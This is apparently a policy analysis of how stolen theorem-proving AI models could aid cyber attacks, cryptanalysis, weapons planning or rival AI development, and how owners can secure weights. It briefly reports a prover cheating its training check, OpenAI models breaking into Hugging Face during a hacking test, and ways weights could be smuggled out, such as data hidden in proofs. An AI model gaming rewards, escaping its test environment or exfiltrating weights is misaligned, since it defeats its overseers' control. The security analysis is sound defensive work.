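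Irregular, a security company that worked with OpenAI, tested Astra on real software and hardware with no planted flaws. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports that Astra solved 86 of 226 challenges, compared with 34 for Sol, but none in the hardest category. Irregular found that Astra's abilities "did not extend to successful attacks against fully hardened targets".

That is in some tension with the Critical label, which is about well-protected systems. In OpenAI's own expert-led tests, Astra was able to break out of a hardened browser and take full control of a hardened operating system. The testers may have defined "hardened" differently. Either way, the case for the label depends heavily on OpenAI's tests, which outsiders cannot repeat without access to the same version of the model.

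### What anyone can already download

The free alternatives to a stolen prover are now quite capable. Saebo, Piccoli and colleagues (2026), in *CyberDualEval*, tested seven closed and three open-weight models on 430 vulnerable programs. They gave each model three separate jobs per program:

- analysis, in which it has to find and explain a flaw
- a proof of concept, in which it has to demonstrate a flaw that the researchers describe
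- an exploit, in which it has to use that flaw to do something unauthorised, such as retrieve private data

The researchers could check success automatically for some of these tasks, usually by running the model's answer against both the vulnerable program and a repaired version. A valid attack had to work on the vulnerable program and fail on the repaired one.

The researchers also had three security experts rate each proof of concept from 1 to 4 by how much work it would save an attacker. A proof of concept at level 1 shows only that the flaw exists and that an input can reach it, while one at level 4 achieves the unauthorised goal or needs only trivial changes to do so. They counted levels 3 and 4, along with all exploits, as risky.

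The open-weight models succeeded on 59% to 64% of these risky requests and almost never refused. Five of the seven closed models refused every request for a proof of concept or an exploit, even the harmless ones, so their measured success on risky requests was zero.

That zero is misleading when judging the risk from theft. About 99.5% of the closed models' recorded refusals came from the provider's content filter or from the provider switching to another model. A thief who copies the weights doesn't copy the filter, so the refusals don't show what the stolen model could do.

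Saebo and colleagues also measured how much a proof of concept helps someone who wants an exploit, which bears directly on the value of a counterexample. They asked two open-weight models, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash and Xiaomi's MiMo V2.6 Pro, to write exploits with and without a working proof of concept:

| Level of the proof of concept | DeepSeek without it | DeepSeek with it | MiMo without it | MiMo with it |
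|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 (strong building block) | 14 of 24 | 17 of 24 | 11 of 24 | 18 of 24 |
| 4 (nearly or fully an attack) | 15 of 27 | 26 of 27 | 21 of 27 | 26 of 27 |

For nine tasks with a level-1 proof of concept, the researchers added a check for exploits, and neither model produced any. A counterexample that only crashes a program would often be at level 1, so a prover that could supply only such inputs would leave most of the work to the thief or to another model. But capable open-weight models are free, so the thief could use the stolen prover to look for flaws and an open-weight model to turn them into exploits.

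The test is an imperfect measure of the baseline. The flaws were already known, so some may have been in the models' training data, and each model had one attempt at each job. The experts gave the same rating in only about half of their paired judgements, although they agreed 82% of the time on whether a proof of concept was risky. Even so, people can already get a lot of help with known flaws for free, so a stolen prover would add the most help for attackers working on flaws nobody has found yet.

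### Whether proof skill brings cyber skill

Models that do best in mathematics also tend to do well in cyber tests. OpenAI published the scores below when it released Astra. FrontierMath Tier 4 is a set of very hard mathematics problems, ExploitGym tests whether a model can write exploits for known flaws, and SRE-Bench tests reverse engineering.

| Model | FrontierMath Tier 4 | ExploitGym | SRE-Bench |
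|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 97.6% | 42.4% | 88.0% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 87.8% | 30.4% | no score |
| Claude Fable 5 | 87.8% | 28.4% | no score |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 83.0% | 30.3% | 55.9% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 73.2% | 22.0% | 12.5% |

Astra is first in every column and Opus 5 is last. But these are five models from two companies, and the newer ones differ from the older ones in more than mathematical ability. Safeguards may also distort the comparison. The ExploitGym scores for the two Fable models come from Mythos, a version with fewer safeguards, and refusals may have lowered Opus 5's scores. FrontierMath problems also require answers that a program can check, so a high score does not show that a model can write long formal proofs.

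The simplest explanation is that both skills follow from general ability. A model that can keep track of a long argument, use tools and recover from mistakes will do better at proofs and at intrusions. Cyber and software engineering skills have improved at similar rates, which fits this explanation. In February AISI estimated that the length of cyber tasks that models complete reliably had doubled every 4.7 months since late 2024. AISI calculated a doubling time of 4.2 months for software engineering, using figures published by the research organisation METR. OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), which first warned that Astra might be Critical, reported advances in coding and cybersecurity together. According to Digital Today, AISI has also suggested that better reasoning and autonomy may explain the cyber gains.

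There are also reasons to expect some skill at proofs to transfer directly to cyber attacks. Someone who proves a program correct has to work out exactly what the code does and consider the cases its author forgot, and an attacker does much the same. Both tasks also suit training by trial and error, because a computer can check whether an attempt worked.

In Irregular's results on a set of 22 short challenges, average success at finding and exploiting vulnerabilities rose from 85% for Sol to 100% for Astra, while success at evasion, meaning avoiding detection, rose only from 51% to 52%. A model can usually check at once whether an exploit works, but not whether anyone has noticed it. The results are a small hint that cyber skill may be improving fastest where success is easy to check, which is also where a prover would be most useful. With so few challenges, this pattern could easily be chance.

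Mistral's bug scan with Leanstral is the closest thing to a direct test of a prover. It shows that a specialised prover can find real faults in ordinary software, but not that any of the five bugs would have let an intruder in, or that a general model of the same size would have found fewer.

Skill at formal proof may be fairly specialised. *MathAdv* (2026) gave models paired tasks to separate mathematical knowledge, informal reasoning and skill at writing Lean proofs. Models often found a useful approach but could not turn it into a formal proof. Hints about the reasoning helped general-purpose models but could make specialised provers perform worse. If a prover cannot make good use of a hint in plain language, it is not safe to assume that its skill will carry over to attacking a messy computer network.

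*Llama-3.1-FoundationAI-SecurityLLM-Reasoning-8B Technical Report* (2026) describes a small model that its developers specialised for cybersecurity and then trained to reason at length. The model kept strong general abilities and did well in mathematics, but became somewhat worse at writing code. So at least a small model can be trained for cybersecurity and still be good at mathematics. This helps only slightly in judging a theorem-proving model, because the report did not test whether training on proofs improves cyber skill.

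Researchers could test how much proof training improves a model's cyber attack skills by training one copy of the model on formal proofs and another for equally long on something unrelated, then giving both the same cyber tasks. There seems to be no published study of this kind. For now, general ability looks like the main cause of these skills, and proof training probably adds something in tasks that involve reading code closely.

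The answer matters much more for the narrow prover that Dalrymple and colleagues proposed, trained only on mathematics and computer science, than for a general model such as Astra, whose owner can measure its cyber skill directly without knowing where that skill came from. If cyber skill comes mostly from general ability, the narrow prover could be fairly weak at intrusions despite being excellent at proofs. But nobody has published a measurement of how much retraining a thief would need to change that.

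### Breaking encryption

Proving a theorem is closest to designing an attack in cryptanalysis, the study of how to break encryption. An encryption scheme is secure only if some mathematical problem is hard, so a theorem that a certain algorithm solves that problem in few enough steps gives the design of an attack. Finding such a theorem does not require operating a network or avoiding detection, so even a narrow prover might be good at cryptanalysis.

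*AICrypto* (2025) found little to worry about when it tested the models of its day on cryptography challenges and proof writing. The models were good at solving equations and trying every possibility, but on harder problems they fell back on familiar attack patterns. Their proofs copied the style of human proofs without showing an understanding of basic terms such as "one-way function" (a function that is easy to compute but hard to reverse).

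That assessment is now out of date for the strongest models. Sixteen months later, Anthropic's unreleased Claude models found the new lattice algorithm described earlier, and the company published machine-checked proofs about it. A model that only copied the style of proofs could not have done that. This is also the clearest published case of one AI system doing both the mathematics and the cryptanalysis.

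Such a result may be useless to a practical attacker, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose the best existing attack on a key of size n takes 2^(0.3n) steps and a new one takes 2^(100 + 0.2n). The new attack's running time grows more slowly, but it is faster only when n is above 1,000. At n = 500, the old attack takes 2¹⁵⁰ steps and the new one takes 2²⁰⁰, so the theorem is a real advance but does not make keys of that size any less safe.

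There is no public evidence that an AI model has broken a standard encryption scheme at the key sizes people use. A practical break would be harder to repair than most software flaws. A company can often fix a bug within days, but replacing an encryption standard takes years, and an attacker who has recorded encrypted messages can read them later. Anthropic's papers give the designers of encryption schemes time to react, whereas a thief who used stolen weights to find a better algorithm would probably keep it secret. The models behind the lattice result were unreleased, so nobody could have downloaded an equivalent. A stolen prover may therefore offer attackers the greatest uplift in cryptanalysis, although the evidence for this is one theoretical result.

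### Testing a particular prover

An owner who claims that a prover would be no use to attackers needs an argument as well as test scores. *Safety case template for frontier AI* (Goemans, Buhl and colleagues, 2024) shows how to build such an argument. The owner starts with specific scenarios, each with an attacker, a method and a target. In one, the model lets a technically minded non-expert find and exploit flaws in critical national infrastructure as well as a cybersecurity apprentice could. The owner then chooses test tasks to represent the scenario, explains why they are good substitutes, and shows that the model does not raise the attacker to that level of skill.

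The template suits the problem of theft in one respect. It covers what the model can do without any safeguards, which is how a thief would have it. The owner would therefore have to test the latest checkpoint with the content filters off and with at least as much computing power as a serious thief could buy.

A narrow theorem prover could be useless to a beginner, since it might not even be able to explain how to run a program, and still help a team of experts find flaws they would have missed. Testing the easiest harmful scenarios first, as Goemans and colleagues recommend, may therefore understate the risk. They reason that a model that cannot help a beginner is unlikely to be a serious concern elsewhere, which is reasonable for a general-purpose model because its skills tend to improve together.

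The owner should therefore test the prover with experts too. One group could use the prover and the best free models to look for unknown flaws in well-tested software, while a similar group used only the free models. The difference between their results would directly estimate the prover's uplift, though only for the kinds of software they tried. The owner would also have to report any flaws to the software's maintainers, and keep the list as secure as the model's weights until the flaws were fixed.

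## Judging its use for weapons design and for building stronger AI

An intruder needs little more than a computer and skill. A weapons maker also needs materials, equipment and practice, and a prover supplies none of these. Guaranteed-safe AI might still help a weapons designer make better predictions, because engineers build a world model to find out how an action leads to harm, and someone who wants to cause harm can use the same results.

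A rival AI developer might train a stolen prover further, hoping to get a stronger general-purpose model, or use it to produce training material for one.

### Choosing the worst plan with a safety model

The sample specification in Dalrymple's ARIA thesis requires the probability of harm from the AI controller, compared with doing nothing, to be below 10⁻⁴. Suppose the controller opens a dam's gates, and engineers are comparing three plans for releasing water after heavy rain. Their world model covers 100,000 equally likely combinations of rainfall, river level and people near the bank.

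| Plan | Combinations in which it causes harm | Probability of harm | Verifier's result |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 5 | 0.00005 | pass |
| B | 200 | 0.002 | fail |
| C | 30,000 | 0.3 | fail |

A plan passes if it causes harm in fewer than ten combinations. Combinations in which the river floods a campsite whatever the gates do don't count, because the plan did not cause that flood. The engineers choose plan A, but a thief who has the same model and wants to hurt people chooses plan C. The comparison with doing nothing also helps the thief, because it excludes harm that would have happened without him.

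The proofs can also be used for safety or for harm. Dalrymple's certificates place a probability between a lower and an upper limit. A safety engineer needs the upper limit on the probability of harm, but an attacker could use the lower limit to seek a proof that a plan causes harm with a probability of at least 0.25 from every starting condition in some set. Dalrymple recognised that the programme would produce a recipe for AI systems that provably follow arbitrary specifications. He worried that the people writing the specifications might overlook some of those affected, and he included a process for consulting affected people, which a thief would skip.

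In practice the thief would hardly need a proof. If he simulates plan C 100 times, about 30 runs will end in harm, give or take nine, which is enough to tell it from the other two plans. An engineer has good reason to want a proof, because her job is much harder to do by simulation. To be 95% confident that plan A's risk is below one in 10,000, she needs about 30,000 runs with no harmful outcomes, but even a plan as safe as A would probably produce one or two in that many.

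The world model is therefore more useful to steal than the prover for this kind of planning. An owner who secures the prover's weights but sends the world model to every contractor leaves the more useful file exposed.

The prover becomes more useful when there are too many plans to simulate, because it could use branch and bound to rule out large groups at once. But ordinary optimisation software might be enough, because an attacker needs only a damaging plan, not the most damaging one.

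### From a prediction to a weapon

The dam is an easy case for the attacker because it already exists. If he can control the gates, he only has to know when to open them, whereas someone who wants a new weapon has to make it first.

Dalrymple's list of possible applications includes infectious disease epidemiology, especially how epidemics develop under different interventions. A health ministry could use an epidemic model to choose between measures, and someone planning an attack could learn from it which measures matter most. But a model of how a disease spreads contains no instructions for making anything in a laboratory.

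Dalrymple also wanted early applications to be well understood, meaning that scientists already agree on the basics and can take the necessary measurements, and that small differences at the start don't greatly change the result. A new weapon would often fail these tests, since nobody has measured its effects. His plan to link models might be more useful to an attacker. In one of his examples, a lockdown in the epidemic model changes the demand for electricity in the power-grid model. Someone with both models could study how disruption in one system spreads to another.

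An example with invented numbers shows who would gain the most from better prediction. Suppose an attempt succeeds only if the plan is sound, the group has the materials and equipment, and someone does the practical work correctly:

| Group | Sound plan | Materials and equipment | Practical work | Chance of success | Chance with a perfect plan |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beginners | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.05 | 0.001 | 0.01 |
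| Equipped experts | 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.081 | 0.81 |

A perfect plan makes each group ten times as likely to succeed, which raises the beginners' chance to only 1 in 100 and the experts' to about 4 in 5. This calculation is too simple because it treats the three requirements as independent, when a group can learn from its failures or pay others for what it lacks. Tegmark and Omohundro discuss a scenario in which terrorists hire a laboratory. Still, a stolen world model would probably be most dangerous if held by a government or a well-funded group that already has everything else it needs.

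### A trial with beginners in a laboratory

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) tested how much AI helps with the practical work. In the summer of 2025, the researchers gave 153 people with minimal laboratory experience eight weeks to work alone on five tasks that together model making a virus from its genetic sequence. They randomly assigned participants to two groups. One could use the ordinary internet, and the other could also use leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI with their safety classifiers switched off.

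Four of the 77 people with AI (5.2%) completed the three central tasks, compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6%). With only nine successes, the trial could easily have missed a moderate effect. Hong and colleagues therefore pooled the results of all the tasks in an analysis they had not planned. They estimated that AI made success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62, so AI could have slightly reduced the chance of success or more than doubled it.

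Some results suggest that the models helped. The AI group did better at growing cells (69% succeeded, against 55%), although this difference could also be chance. A larger share of the AI group reached 21 of the 22 intermediate steps that the researchers tracked. But the models often recommended the wrong materials for the task that depended most on exact choices, and both groups rated YouTube as their most helpful resource.

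The models in the trial are now more than a year old. Newer ones may well give better advice about materials, though it is less clear how much they can improve a beginner's manual skill. The trial also tested chatbots, not a prover or a formal world model, and its participants were beginners, for whom a better plan makes little difference in the invented example above. So the trial is mildly reassuring about an amateur with a stolen prover, but it doesn't show how much a good world model would help people who already have a laboratory and know how to use it.

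### The proof checker as a source of rewards

A rival AI developer has no such practical obstacles, because training a model takes only computers, data and some way to score the results. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts a task many times, and training makes the behaviour that led to good scores more likely. A proof checker can score each proof automatically, giving 1 if it accepts the proof and 0 if not, whereas scoring an essay takes a human reader or another fallible model. Tegmark and Omohundro compare the search for proofs to chess and Go, where AI has already mastered searching through an enormous number of possibilities.

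One common training method compares several attempts at the same problem. If the checker accepts one attempt out of four, the scores are 1, 0, 0 and 0, and the average is 0.25. Training then makes the model more likely to repeat the successful attempt, which is 0.75 above the average, and less likely to repeat the others, which are 0.25 below it. If all four succeed or all four fail, every score equals the average, and the model learns nothing from the problem.

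Suppose the model succeeds with probability p on each independent attempt. Then:

chance that four attempts teach it something = 1 − p⁴ − (1 − p)⁴

This is about 88% when p is 0.5, but only 4% when p is 0.01 or 0.99. A developer therefore needs a large supply of problems that the model can solve some of the time.

*Automating Formal Verification with Reinforcement Learning and Recursive Inference* (2026) shows how this affects the choice of training material. It compares Lean with Dafny, a programming language in which automatic solvers do much of the proving. On one collection of verified programs, the tested models together solved 95.9% of the Dafny tasks but only 44.2% of the Lean tasks. The paper therefore recommends training smaller models on Dafny, using a different set of problems. The models together had solved 83.0% of that set, so it is easy enough to produce frequent rewards but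 still leaves room for improvement.

Developers can also generate new problems automatically. *Scaling Lean Theorem Proving for Real-World Code Verification* (Ganguly, Raghunathan and colleagues, 2026) describes a system in which one AI agent writes programs that solve competitive programming problems. Software translates the programs into Lean, and a second agent writes claims about them, including some intended to be false. A prover then has to prove or refute each claim. From 2,356 programming problems, the system produced 2,045 usable programs and 11,533 claims without expert labeling.

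Ganguly and colleagues' own prover proved 52.7% of a sample of 2,000 claims, with 30 minutes for each. That is close to the ideal rate in the formula, but it is an average over different claims. If the prover always succeeds on half of them and never on the rest, it has nothing to learn from any of them. Ganguly and colleagues did not train a model on the claims, so their value for training is untested.

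Proofs have an advantage over ordinary software tests as rewards, because a model can learn to pass the tests without doing the job. In ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), Dalrymple argued that a proof checker is much harder to cheat because the program has to be correct in every case. He wanted AI companies to use the programme's tools to train their models in formal reasoning, though he expected many of the abilities needed to arrive by default. Still, LongCat-Flash-Prover learned to cheat through a weakness in its training check, and a model trained against a flawed Lean kernel could earn rewards for exploiting the flaw.

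A rival does not have to steal the tools or the problem generator, because Lean and Dafny are free and Ganguly and colleagues have published the generator's design. A stolen prover would give the rival a higher success rate on hard problems. If the rival's own model succeeds once in 100 attempts and the stolen one succeeds half the time, the stolen model will learn from about 22 times as many groups of four attempts, so the rival could improve it much faster than its own model.

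### How far proof training improves other skills

That head start matters for general AI only if a model that gets better at proofs also gets better at other work. The evidence for this is mixed, and much of it comes from related kinds of training.

In *Counterexample Generation via Per-Theorem Symbolic Verifiers*, Zouak, Boukhalfa and colleagues (2026) trained a small model to disprove false mathematical statements, which they made by removing one condition from a true theorem. For example, every prime number greater than 2 is odd, but without "greater than 2" the statement is false, and 2 is the counterexample. A short Python program checked each answer. The model first learned to imitate 1,000 worked examples, then went through reinforcement learning with the program's result as the reward.

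| Test | Before training | After imitation | After reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finding new counterexamples | 30% | 35% | 50% |
| Recognising true theorems | 27% | 0% | 65% |
| GSM8K (school word problems) | 83% | 82% | 88% |
| MATH-500 (competition problems) | 13% | 55% | 65% |

The first two rows come from the main training run, and the trained models' scores in the other rows are averages over four runs. The jump on MATH-500 is partly misleading, because the original model often failed to give its answer in the required format and imitation taught it to do so. GSM8K is a better test of reasoning, since the model already knew the format. Its GSM8K score rose five percentage points with reinforcement learning and did not rise with imitation.

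Imitation training used only false statements, so the model began producing "counterexamples" to true theorems as well. A simple pass-or-fail reward fixed this. A reward with partial credit worked equally well for finding counterexamples but raised the recognition of true theorems only to 34%. It gave points for meeting some of the conditions, so a wrong counterexample scored higher than none. A developer with an accurate checker can therefore still teach a model a bad habit by turning the checker's verdicts into the wrong scores.

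Zouak and colleagues ran each stage on a single consumer graphics card, and reinforcement learning took about nine hours. Almost anyone could repeat that without stealing a model. But their checker was not a formal proof checker, and they measured improvement only in mathematics.

*OptProver* (2026) is closer to how a real prover is trained. Its developers took a model that could already write formal proofs and trained it further on proofs about optimisation, the mathematics of finding the best available choice. With 32 attempts at each problem, the model then solved 49 problems instead of 42 on ProofNet, a general set of undergraduate problems. Its results on miniF2F, another general set, stayed about the same with that many attempts. The training therefore helped with some other formal mathematics, but that is much closer to optimisation proofs than ordinary coding is.

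Related kinds of training have given null results:

- *LLM-Based FORM Code Generation with Verification-Driven Fine-Tuning* (2026) describes training a model on checked programs in FORM, a language for symbolic algebra. Its score on HumanEval, a set of 164 short programming tasks, went from 63.4% to 62.8%, a difference of one task. It also lost 1.5 percentage points on a sample of GSM8K and 2.6 on a broad test of knowledge.
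- *What Really Improves Mathematical Reasoning* reports controlled experiments on adding computer code to a model's training data. The code greatly improved programming but had only a limited effect on other abilities, particularly reasoning.

These results don't rule out a benefit from proofs, because FORM programs are not proofs and the model's developers adjusted only about 0.5% of its parameters to preserve its other abilities.

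Mistral AI's *Leanstral 1.5* (2026) offers a more hopeful case. The company says it trained this prover primarily for mathematics, but that the prover is also strong at verifying code. For example, it proved that the work needed to insert or delete an item in a certain self-balancing data structure grows only with the logarithm of the number of items. However, part of its training took place in a coding environment, where it edited files and ran commands, so the published results don't show how much of its skill with code came from proofs.

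None of these studies trained a model on formal proofs alone and then tested its ordinary coding ability. On present evidence, reinforcement learning against a proof checker probably brings modest gains in related mathematics, but wider benefits are unproven, so a specialised prover is a doubtful shortcut to stronger general AI. A large developer that trains for much longer might get different results and might not publish them.

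### General models against specialised provers

The rival may not need a specialised prover. Ganguly and colleagues gave Anthropic's general-purpose model Claude Fable 5 a set of Lean tools and a program called EasyProver, without further training. EasyProver lets the model divide a proof into parts and give each part to a fresh copy of itself, which can divide its part again. A copy may spend dozens of steps on one intermediate result but pass back only that result, so the main copy doesn't have to keep track of every failed attempt. The hardest proofs used more than 300 copies.

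They compared its score on PutnamBench, a formal version of problems from the Putnam competition, with the published scores of other systems. With Mistral's figure for Leanstral added, some of the main results are:

| System | Type | PutnamBench problems proved |
|---|---|---|
| Goedel-Prover-V2 | specialised | 13.0% |
| LongCat-Flash-Prover | specialised | 41.5% |
| Leanstral 1.5 | specialised, open-weight | 87.4% |
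| Seed-Prover 1.5 | specialised | 87.9% |
| Claude Fable 5 with EasyProver | general-purpose | 99.6% |

The gap is much wider on NTP4VC, a set of 600 proof tasks from checking industrial software. In an earlier study, specialised provers proved at most 3% of them and general-purpose models less than 2%. Fable 5 with EasyProver proved 588 and showed that another nine were false.

The comparison between the two types of model is unfair. Fable 5 is newer than several of its competitors, and the systems had very different amounts of computing power. Ganguly and colleagues did not test Fable 5 without EasyProver or put a specialised prover into EasyProver, so the division of labour may account for much of the result. Fable 5 may also have seen informal solutions to some of the Putnam problems during training. The results still show that a general-purpose model can prove nearly everything in these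 collections without special training.

Specialised provers can be much cheaper. Leanstral uses only 6 billion of its 119 billion parameters at a time, and Mistral AI puts its cost at about $4 per Putnam problem, compared with at least $300 for Seed-Prover. Its results also improve steadily with more computing, from 44 of the 672 problems solved with a limit of 50,000 tokens per attempt to 244 with 200,000 and 587 with 4 million. A test on a small budget would therefore badly understate its strength.

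Research mathematics is still much harder for these systems. *Improving semantic equivalence in research-level math formalization* (2026) tested seven models on definitions, statements and proofs from 27 real Lean projects. The best completed about one proof in four. Lean could process 78% of the statements Goedel-Prover wrote, the highest rate of any model tested, but only about 30% of its statements had the intended meaning.

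That weakness matters for safety proofs, because a valid proof of the wrong statement guarantees nothing useful. The best model in the test was a general-purpose one that the researchers had trained on about 4,000 examples from other projects. The training nearly doubled the share of proofs it completed, although it produced no more statements that Lean could process. The researchers concluded that the model had learned how projects express their mathematics, rather than becoming better at Lean in general. A prover for power grids would probably need similar training on how grid engineers describe their systems.

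### Whether there is a separate prover to guard

If general-purpose models prove as well as specialised ones, there may be no separate prover to guard. The owner of a general model already has strong reasons to protect it, such as its skill at cyber attacks, and using it for safety proofs would add little to the danger of theft. Refusing to build a specialised prover would not make the world much safer if the company's general model could do the same work. The company would still have to protect its world models separately.

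If a narrow prover is good enough, the owner can use a less dangerous model. People, perhaps with help from a well-guarded general model, could write the world model and the specification, and the narrow prover could search for the proof. An owner can test this by having the narrow prover attempt a sample of the proofs that a project needs and using the general model only for those it can't find. If Leanstral is good enough, the owner doesn't need to protect its weights, because anyone can already download them.

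It matters how the owner made the prover narrow. Heavy training on Lean left Goedel-Prover-V2 almost unable to use other software tools, although the general model it came from used them well. *Awakening the Sleeping Agent* (2026) reports that 100 examples of the prover using only a Lean search tool raised its score on a general test of tool use from near zero to 83.8%, close to the original model's 89.4%. The researchers concluded that the specialised training had suppressed the ability without removing it.

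The recovery was incomplete. The retrained prover often called a tool when none was relevant, and its accuracy in recognising such cases fell from 95.8% to 21.7%. Using tools is also a much simpler skill than breaking into a network. But a thief could certainly obtain 100 examples.

Dalrymple and his co-authors proposed a narrow prover trained only on mathematics and computer science from the start. Such a prover would have fewer hidden abilities for a thief to recover, though it might also be harder to make strong. If the owner instead starts with a general model and relies on specialised training to make it safe, the owner should test both the finished prover and a copy retrained as a thief would retrain it.

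## Protecting the model from theft and copying

Someone can steal a theorem-proving model by copying the file that contains its weights, but its owner can also lose control of the model or its abilities in other ways. An employee can take the training method to a rival, a customer can train a cheaper model on the prover's answers, and the prover can get out of the environment in which its owner is testing it. These losses call for different defences. For example, limiting how much data can leave the owner's computers works very well against someone copying the prover's weights but poorly against someone copying its ability to find proofs.

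### RAND's attackers and security levels

The best-known guide to protecting model weights is *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), by Sella Nevo, Dan Lahav and colleagues at RAND. They sort attackers into five classes by the people, time and money they can put into one operation, and define a security level for each class. A developer is at security level 3 (SL3), for example, if its defences would probably stop an attacker of the third class.

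| Security level | Attackers it should stop | Typical resources for one operation |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs | One person, several days, up to $1,000 |
| SL2 | Professionals looking for easy targets | One person, several weeks, up to $10,000 |
| SL3 | Crime syndicates and insiders | Ten experienced people, several months, up to $1 million |
| SL4 | Routine operations by leading state cyber agencies | 100 people, a year, up to $10 million |
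| SL5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable states | 1,000 people, several years, up to $1 billion |

An owner therefore has to consider who would want the prover. Those with the most to gain, such as experts looking for flaws in well-tested software or a government that wants to break encryption, are probably already well equipped. If the prover is far ahead of the free ones, SL3 is not enough, because the most dangerous thieves are in the last two rows of the table. If it is only slightly ahead, a state would have little reason to steal it.

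RAND describes 38 ways of gaining access to a model's weights. *Picking AI's Brain*, a summary by the law firm Hogan Lovells, notes that they fall into nine categories, including running unauthorised code and compromising existing credentials. Some, such as bribing an employee or walking into the building, need little computing skill. RAND also estimated how feasible each route is for each class of attacker, as Irregular's *Securing AI Model Weights* explains.

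With so many routes, perfecting one defence achieves little. Suppose an attacker has a 5% chance of success on each of 38 independent routes and tries them all:

chance that at least one works = 1 − 0.95³⁸ ≈ 86%

Closing one route completely only reduces the overall chance of theft to 85%, while halving the chance on every route reduces it to 62%. Real routes are not independent, and an attacker would start with the most promising one. Still, an owner usually gains more from strengthening the weakest defences than from continuing to improve the best one.

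RAND expected companies to need help from their governments to reach SL5. Some of the measures it proposed for that level, including isolated networks and physical limits on how fast data can leave, suit a prover unusually well.

The resource estimates in the table are also based on human hackers. In AISI's tests, models completed an intrusion without human help that would take an expert about 20 hours. One person with such a model may be able to do what RAND expected of a team, so defences that met SL3 in 2024 may no longer meet it.

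Developers have used RAND's scale, or something like it, mostly to set targets. In 2025 Google DeepMind's safety framework recommended protection in line with SL2 for models that could greatly help with cyber attacks, and SL4 for models that could fully automate AI research. SL2 looks low for a strong prover, since it isn't meant to stop a criminal gang. Anthropic said that year that it had designed its stricter security standard to stop criminal groups and most other attackers, but not states that specifically target the company. These are the companies' stated aims, and they don't show what level either had reached by late 2026. Anyone judging an owner's security claim should ask for an outside test in which professionals with a stated budget tried to reach the weights.

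### Employees and other insiders

Unlike an outsider, an employee who works with the weights may already have permission to read them. The same is true of invited users, such as the academic researchers who had access to Meta's model before it leaked.

The number of people with access matters a great deal. Suppose that in any year each of them has a one in 1,000 chance of being willing to steal the weights, whether for money, out of conviction or under threat:

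| People with access | Chance that at least one is willing | Chance that at least two are willing |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 63% | 26% |
| 100 | 9.5% | 0.5% |
| 20 | 2% | 0.02% |

The middle column shows the risk if any one person with access can copy the weights alone, and the last column shows the risk if two people must approve every copy. Cutting access from 1,000 people to 20 and requiring two approvals reduces the risk from about two in three to about one in 5,000. The calculation assumes that people act independently. The real risk with two approvals could be lower, because two willing colleagues might never find each other, or higher, because an intelligence service could recruit both.

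Very few people need access to the weights of a finished prover, because an engineer who wants a safety proof can submit a theorem and get an answer without touching them. Restricting access is harder while researchers are still improving the model, because they copy it, retrain it and compare versions. An owner who stops training can therefore secure the weights much better than one who continues, but will fall behind.

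### Stolen training methods

A rival can also steal the method for making a prover. In one respect this is worth less than the weights, because the rival still has to pay for the training. But the method stays useful longer, since the rival can use it again for the next model.

Such knowledge is very hard to guard because there is so little of it. For instance, Zouak and colleagues needed an experiment to learn that a plain pass-or-fail reward worked better than partial credit, but anyone who has heard the result can use it without repeating the experiment. An employee can remember dozens of such facts and take them to a new job, and limits on data transfer would not prevent this.

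Much of the method for building provers is already public. The remaining secrets are probably details that a company learned at great expense, such as which problems to train on, in what order, and which promising ideas failed. The company can divide this knowledge among teams so that few people know all of it, but this makes it harder for the teams to help each other.

### A model that leaves its test environment

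In July 2026, during a test of their hacking skills, OpenAI's models broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. A model that can do this could also, in principle, send out its own weights or let somebody else in, even if no thief was involved at the start.

A prover is easier to isolate than a model being tested for hacking, which needs tools and a network to attack. A prover needs a theorem, a proof checker and a library of earlier results, all of which fit on a computer with no outside connection. The owner can carry in new theorems and carry out the finished proofs.

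A Lean file is a program that can run commands while Lean is building it, so a proof from an untrusted prover could attack the computer that checks it. Like the people who certified the Riemann proof, an owner can export every proof as plain data and then check it on a machine that has no access to the model's weights.

### A cap on the output

Proofs are usually much smaller than the model's weights, so an owner can make the weights harder to steal by limiting the total data that may leave the prover's computer.

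The time a thief needs is the size of the weights divided by the speed of the connection. If a model has a trillion weights and each takes up one byte, the whole file is 10¹² bytes, or 1 terabyte (TB). A connection of one gigabit a second carries 125 million bytes a second:

10¹² ÷ (1.25 × 10⁸) = 8,000 seconds, or about 2.2 hours

A thief could copy a 1,000-gigabyte (GB) model file in a few hours. If the owner limits outgoing data to 1 GB a day, copying it takes 1,000 days, or more than two and a half years. That gives the owner far longer to notice the theft, and by the time the copy is complete, the model may be no better than a free one.

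Anthropic announced in May 2025 that it limits the rate at which data can leave the systems that hold the weights of its general-purpose models. But a popular chatbot that gives 10 million replies a day of 4,000 bytes each sends out 40 GB a day, and a cap that permits this would also let a thief copy a trillion weights, at one byte each, in 25 days.

A prover can work under a cap much smaller than 1 GB a day. Suppose a typical proof has 1,000 lines of 50 bytes each, or 50,000 bytes. An owner who needs 200 proofs a day could set the cap at 10 million bytes (10 MB), and sending out the weights would then take 100,000 days, or about 274 years. A very large proof would need special permission. At 50 bytes a line, the Riemann proof's 17 million lines come to 850 MB, which could be sent in a day under the 1 GB cap but would take 85 days under the 10 MB cap.

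A thief can halve the copying time by storing each weight in half a byte instead of one, usually with some loss of quality. Some provers are also small already. Under a cap of 1 GB a day, copying one the size of Mistral's Leanstral, which has 119 billion weights, would take 119 days at one byte per weight, or about 60 at half a byte. An owner should therefore base the cap on the smallest version of the model still worth stealing.

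A limit on outgoing data has to cover every way data can leave, including backups and broken drives sent for repair, because a cap on network traffic does not stop a technician from walking out with a disk. This is one reason the number of people with access matters so much.

An intruder who controls the prover's computer might also hide data inside valid proofs, using variable names or the order of steps, which make no difference to the proof checker. If he can hide one byte in every hundred under the 10 MB daily cap, he gets out 100,000 bytes a day. At that rate, the weights would take about 27,000 years, but a 50-page description of the training method, at roughly 150,000 bytes, would take a day and a half. A program outside the prover could rename all the variables in a standard way, but it would be hard to remove every choice that could carry hidden data.

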